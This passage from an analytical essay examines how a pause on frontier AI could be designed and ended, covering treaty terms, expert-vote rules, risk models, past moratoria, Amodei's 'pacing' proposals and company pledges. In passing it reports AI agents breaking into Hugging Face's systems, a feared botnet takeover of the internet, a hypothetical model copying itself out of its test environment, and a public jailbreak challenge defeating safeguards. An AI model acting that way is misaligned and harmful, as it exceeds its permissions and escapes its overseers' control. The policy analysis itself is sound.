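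In Finke's plan, a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Member countries would have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke also suggests that an expert council estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Countries would end the agreement if the chance was "substantially lower" with it in place. This must be a slip, because countries should keep the agreement if it substantially lowers the risk.

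### Who benefits from a deadlock?

Under Finke's plan, the stop would end if the parties disagreed, because an extension needs every party's consent. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, which makes 33 countries. If each were 98% likely to accept an extension, independently of the others, the chance that all 33 would accept would be 0.98³³, or about 51%. The agreement would lapse almost half the time, even though nearly every government wanted to keep it.

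If the agreement instead lasted until all 33 countries voted to end it, the halt could continue even though nearly every government wanted it over. If each country was 98% likely to vote to end it, the halt would still survive almost half the time. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of countries decide, which would help whichever default was chosen.

If a halt expires by default, people who want to keep it have to make the case for extending it; otherwise, people who want to resume development have to make the case for ending it. The better default depends on whether resuming too early would be worse than waiting too long. If resuming too early could kill everyone, while waiting would delay new medicines and economic growth by some years, the halt should continue by default. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is very unlikely will prefer a halt that expires. A continuing halt would be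 easier to defend if governments had to vote on it regularly and explain their votes, but MIRI's three-year reviews require no such vote.

Finke warns that if an agreement has a known end date, developers who expect it to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a burst of training, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would lobby governments at the same time.

### Leaving, cheating and switching off a rival

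Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have time to respond. Four months is short notice for an international agreement. In a study of 86 agreements, about seven in ten required longer.

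If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because governments have used such clauses in ways that others disputed. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states.

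A country that left either of MIRI's agreements would have to give up its large chip clusters. A government that wanted to resume AI development would therefore gain nothing by leaving, and might stay in and cheat instead.

Finke assumes that no member could physically stop another from cheating, so the main penalty would be a damaged reputation. A government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, which is one reason to give it a lawful way to withdraw. Finke does not say how the other members should treat a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

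The alternative is for countries to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development elsewhere by withholding its key. MIRI's November agreement mentions a harsher version, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. With either device, a government that declared the halt over could not resume development unless every country with a key or a switch agreed. A rival could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade or Taiwan, which would make governments reluctant to install it.

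### How to count the experts

If scientists decide, someone has to turn their opinions into a yes or a no. Consider an invented survey of 100 experts who estimate the chance that resuming frontier AI development would cause a catastrophe. Sixty of them put it at 0.5%, 30 at 5%, and ten at 30%. Three reasonable rules give different answers:

- If a majority must put the risk below 1%, the stop ends, because 60 experts do.
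- If 90% of the experts must put it below 1%, the stop continues.
- If the average estimate must be below 1%, the stop continues, because the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8%.

If new research persuades the 30 experts in the middle to lower their estimate to 0.5%, 90 experts will be below 1% and the 90% rule will end the stop. The average will still be 3.45%, so the averaging rule will not end the stop unless the 10 most worried experts also lower their estimates to less than 5.5%.

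A majority rule ignores how worried the minority is, which is a serious fault if the minority might be right about extinction. An average counts that worry, but one person can abuse it. If 99 experts answered 0.5% and one answered 100%, the average would be about 1.5%, and that one person would have blocked the restart. A government could discard the most extreme answers, but those might be the ones it most needed to hear. The government should at least choose the rule before the survey, because afterwards everyone will know which rule gives the result they want.

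### When does waiting stop helping?

Finke cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) as an example of work that expects limits on AI to end, but they actually argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

In one simple model, each level of technology carries some risk of catastrophe per year. If the world stays at one level forever and the risk there is above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. To survive indefinitely, humanity has to reach a level where the risk falls towards zero, and faster progress gets it there sooner. Stop AI makes a similar argument against building superintelligence, but the argument also counts against a permanent halt if the world remains dangerous without superintelligence.

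The result is a weaker argument against a halt to AI alone, because it assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. A halt to AI would let work on vaccines and other protection continue. Much of the danger may also come from building something new rather than from living with what already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress has no clear effect on that kind of risk, and that stopping can reduce it. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero, which could be compatible with a long pause on one technology.

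*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a more direct test. Let w be the monthly danger from AI systems that already exist, A the total danger after development resumes, and m the fraction of A that a month of safety research removes. A pause reduces overall risk when mA is greater than w. If A is 10% and w is 0.1%, a month of research has to remove more than 1% of the danger after development resumes. Without any safety research, a pause only adds months of exposure to existing models.

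In Gan's model, safety research also makes existing systems safer, so a pause worth starting remains worth continuing as long as research stays equally productive. The pause stops reducing risk once research slows so much that a month of it removes less danger than the month adds. Other costs, such as a rival catching up, could justify ending the pause earlier. Whoever decides when to end it will have difficulty because nobody has measured m.

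A legislature could also make two promises that conflict. Gan considers a rule that limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development, using estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule permits. Bringing it within the limit would take at least 17 months, even if a company used all its computing power for safety research. The rule allows 30 months for all development. If safety research were half as productive, this work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. A law with both limits should specify which one takes priority.

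### Lifting a halt in stages

Under an agreement that limits training computation, governments could raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, let companies train a few models at the new limit under supervision, and wait a year before considering 10²⁶. If one of those models tried to copy itself out of its test environment, governments could restore the 10²⁴ limit.

Restoring the limit would prevent more such models but would not undo the one that caused alarm. If the company has published that model's weights, nobody can recall them. Each stage therefore needs separate permissions for training, internal use and release.

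The waiting period matters because new evidence can quickly overturn a reassuring result. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator who had relaxed the rules after the first result would have wanted to tighten them again within a week.

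Governments could also watch for accidents and misuse. A database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors. A year with few incidents during a halt would be only weak evidence that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

Under MIRI's November agreement, the halt as a whole would continue if the United States and China disagreed, but an emergency restriction would lapse after 30 days if either government refused to approve it. If the limit were raised in stages, it would be safer for emergency restrictions also to stay in force until both governments agreed to remove them.

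### How earlier moratoria ended

Some people fear that a temporary halt to AI would become permanent, while others fear that companies or armed forces would end it too soon. Both have happened with other technologies.

Nuclear testing offers an example of each. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, without a binding treaty, while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever, and had evidently prepared while the halt was in force. The halt had already collapsed when a treaty banned above-ground tests in 1963, although people sometimes cite that ban as a temporary halt that became permanent. The treaty also still allowed tests underground. In 1992, by contrast, Congress stopped American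 nuclear tests for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt, and it was still holding more than 30 years later.

Biologists have usually resumed research they had paused, though often later than planned. Their 1974 pause on combining DNA from different organisms lasted less than a year. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict containment rules, which it loosened over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. This gradual loosening is probably the best precedent for lifting a halt in stages. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but the pause lasted a year.

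In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review process, although the dispute about the risks continued. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous experiments of this kind. By then many people suspected that the Covid-19 pandemic had started in a laboratory, but nobody had proved it. Governments may stop research again because of changes in politics as well as changes in the evidence.

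These few famous cases do not give a reliable rate for either kind of failure, but they do suggest what to look for. The Soviet Union broke a halt that no treaty or inspector enforced, because it wanted better weapons. The American halt of 1992 lasted in part because the country already had a large arsenal and could maintain it without explosions. The biologists wanted to resume their work, and new rules gave them a way to do so.

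AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to resume, and armed forces would have military ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A pause on those terms could end if a single rival resumed. A voluntary pause, or one between a few governments that cannot check on each other, is more likely to end too early than to become permanent. A law like Sanders's data centre moratorium is more likely to outlast the reasons for it, because Congress would have to act to lift it and many voters would have other reasons to keep it.

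## Is a call to slow down a demand to stop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). A second part followed on November 30.

Amodei gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

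He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a remark that Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

### Little to do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models very valuable for safety research, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

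This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also asked for regulators, audits and liability rules, and governments could have worked on those without a stronger model. Amodei himself has complained that governments are slow, and his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

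The argument that current models are so useful for research also seems to support a full pause now, since researchers could study these models while nobody trained stronger ones. Amodei therefore needs other reasons to oppose a pause. In the second essay, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

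That last promise depends on Anthropic changing its mind. PauseAI wants developers to wait until someone has shown that a system is safe, whereas Amodei would continue until his own company concluded that safety was impossible.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, about the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators.

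In November Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to the passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). So although he rejects a general halt, his law could stop individual projects. The main difference from the Sanders-Casar bill is that the bill would pause advanced training until a new department was ready, while Amodei's plan would let training continue until an official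 objected.

### What would stop, and for how long

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the one Amodei wants the law to require. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models' capabilities. The rule does not cover safety research. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

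Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It has promised to wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Like the 2023 letter, the promise combines a minimum period with a test, but Anthropic, which wants to resume, also decides whether the test has been met.

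In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different approach, with limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt the same limits, and each would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

| Measure | Target | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | After 14 days |
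| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | The same use, at every frontier company | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest, when Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| Government block in Amodei's proposed law | A model that poses an unacceptable risk | A government decision |
| Pachocki's common limits | Models beyond the next limit | When the company reaches a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |

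Each of these is a limited stop. They would halt much less than most campaigners want to halt, and the two waiting periods would end on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. Pachocki's limits are the closest to a pause that lasts until safety is shown, though each company would apply them to itself.

### Is the slowdown too small to matter?

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he revised this to 85, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström himself wants the driver to stop. He reckons that if six more generations of models separate Anthropic from an AI that nobody can control, six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days.

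Even that overstates the delay, as Häggström points out, because it assumes that nothing advances during the wait. In practice Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2), so a 14-day wait delays progress by only about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days. The delay grows with the size of the improvement. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay progress by seven days.

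Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to make fuller estimates. All of them are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

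Lifland expects the six-week delay to pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is talking about a company's lead over its rivals, which can shrink by six weeks while the field as a whole hardly slows, especially if the company's own research continues.

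Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. On LessWrong, a commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. During the pause, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such work can make a short delay worthwhile even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

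Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume the work as slowly as they could without losing the race. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

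Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but hopes to gain an extra year or two. If the United States slowed down alone to gain that much time, it would lose its lead unless it also held China back. He supports chip export controls for this purpose. Otherwise, his plan depends on global coordination, which he considers hard to verify.

### Does it help China, or Anthropic?

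Leavy (2026), who opposes a slowdown, argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would hurt American companies that publish their models' weights. Amodei wants inspectors inside the developer, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China already leads in models with published weights. According to Leavy, people downloaded China's Qwen three billion times in six months.

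Rules of this kind would burden companies that publish their models' weights more than they would burden Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights secret. But a published model is hard to recall, which is also a good reason to test it carefully before release. If Lifland is right that the measures Anthropic has taken so far delay dangerous capabilities by days or weeks, those measures should not worry Leavy much.

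In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. A law that required the tests Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. But the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn may also soon apply for jobs there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts.

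Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this by making embedded evaluators compulsory. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably not ask for either. Who would pay the evaluators remains unresolved.

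American competition law is also an obstacle to companies slowing down together. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, since such deals usually hurt customers. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

### From promises to pause to the White House accord

AI companies had promised to stop under certain conditions before 2026. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up.

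Anthropic then moved away from stopping on its own. In January 2026 Amodei thought it was fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In February the company dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. In June it called for a way for companies to slow down together, and in July Amodei signed the employees' statement on pacing AI development. Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

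By November, Anthropic had nevertheless delayed a training run on its own. Its 2023 policy was a promise made in advance, which outsiders could hold the company to, whereas it chose the terms of the November delay itself and can change them.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord fits on one page and asks for four things, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*:

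- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment and block cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run these controls;
- an outside auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

None of the four stops any training, internal use or release. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If an auditor found a dangerous model, the board committee would oversee the repairs, and the company would decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.

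The accord mentions future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu.

### "We will stop if the others do"

Some company leaders would accept a full stop if their rivals stopped too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took this position in January, and the Stop the AI Race marchers want every major lab to adopt it.

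A conditional pledge differs from the other demands in what starts and ends the halt. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a pause would have begun when the company's safeguards fell behind. PauseAI's pause would end when people knew how to build AI safely. The conditional pledge takes effect when rivals stop, which removes competition as a reason to continue. It lapses when one of them resumes, whether or not AI has become any safer.

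A LessWrong commenter explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads the race, but only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake.

Suppose a joint stop would raise the chance to 90%, and the rivals would follow Anthropic's example with probability r. Stopping first then gives a chance of 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r), which exceeds 80% only if r is more than two-thirds. If Anthropic thought its rivals were nearly as careful as itself, and put their figure at 75% instead of 60%, r would only have to exceed one-third. So the more a company trusts itself over its rivals, the more confident it must be that they will follow. Every company tends to trust itself, which may be why all of them can favour a joint stop while none stops first.

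Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. His camp calls its position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Stopping might change r itself, because governments would find it hard to ignore a leading developer that gave up billions of dollars out of fear. Nobody has tried it, so this effect is as speculative as the commenter's percentages.

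A conditional promise can also never take effect. The 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests enters into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, so it has never entered into force. A pledge to stop if the three or four leading AI companies did the same would be easier to trigger than one that also required China to stop, but it would offer less protection against a Chinese competitor.

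The companies would also need to know whether a rival had stopped. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and for this purpose their limited independence may matter less than Karpf fears. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, but METR was still free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence. An evaluator with the same rights could probably report that a training run had stopped without revealing how the company trains its models. But no comparable evaluators work inside the Chinese companies.
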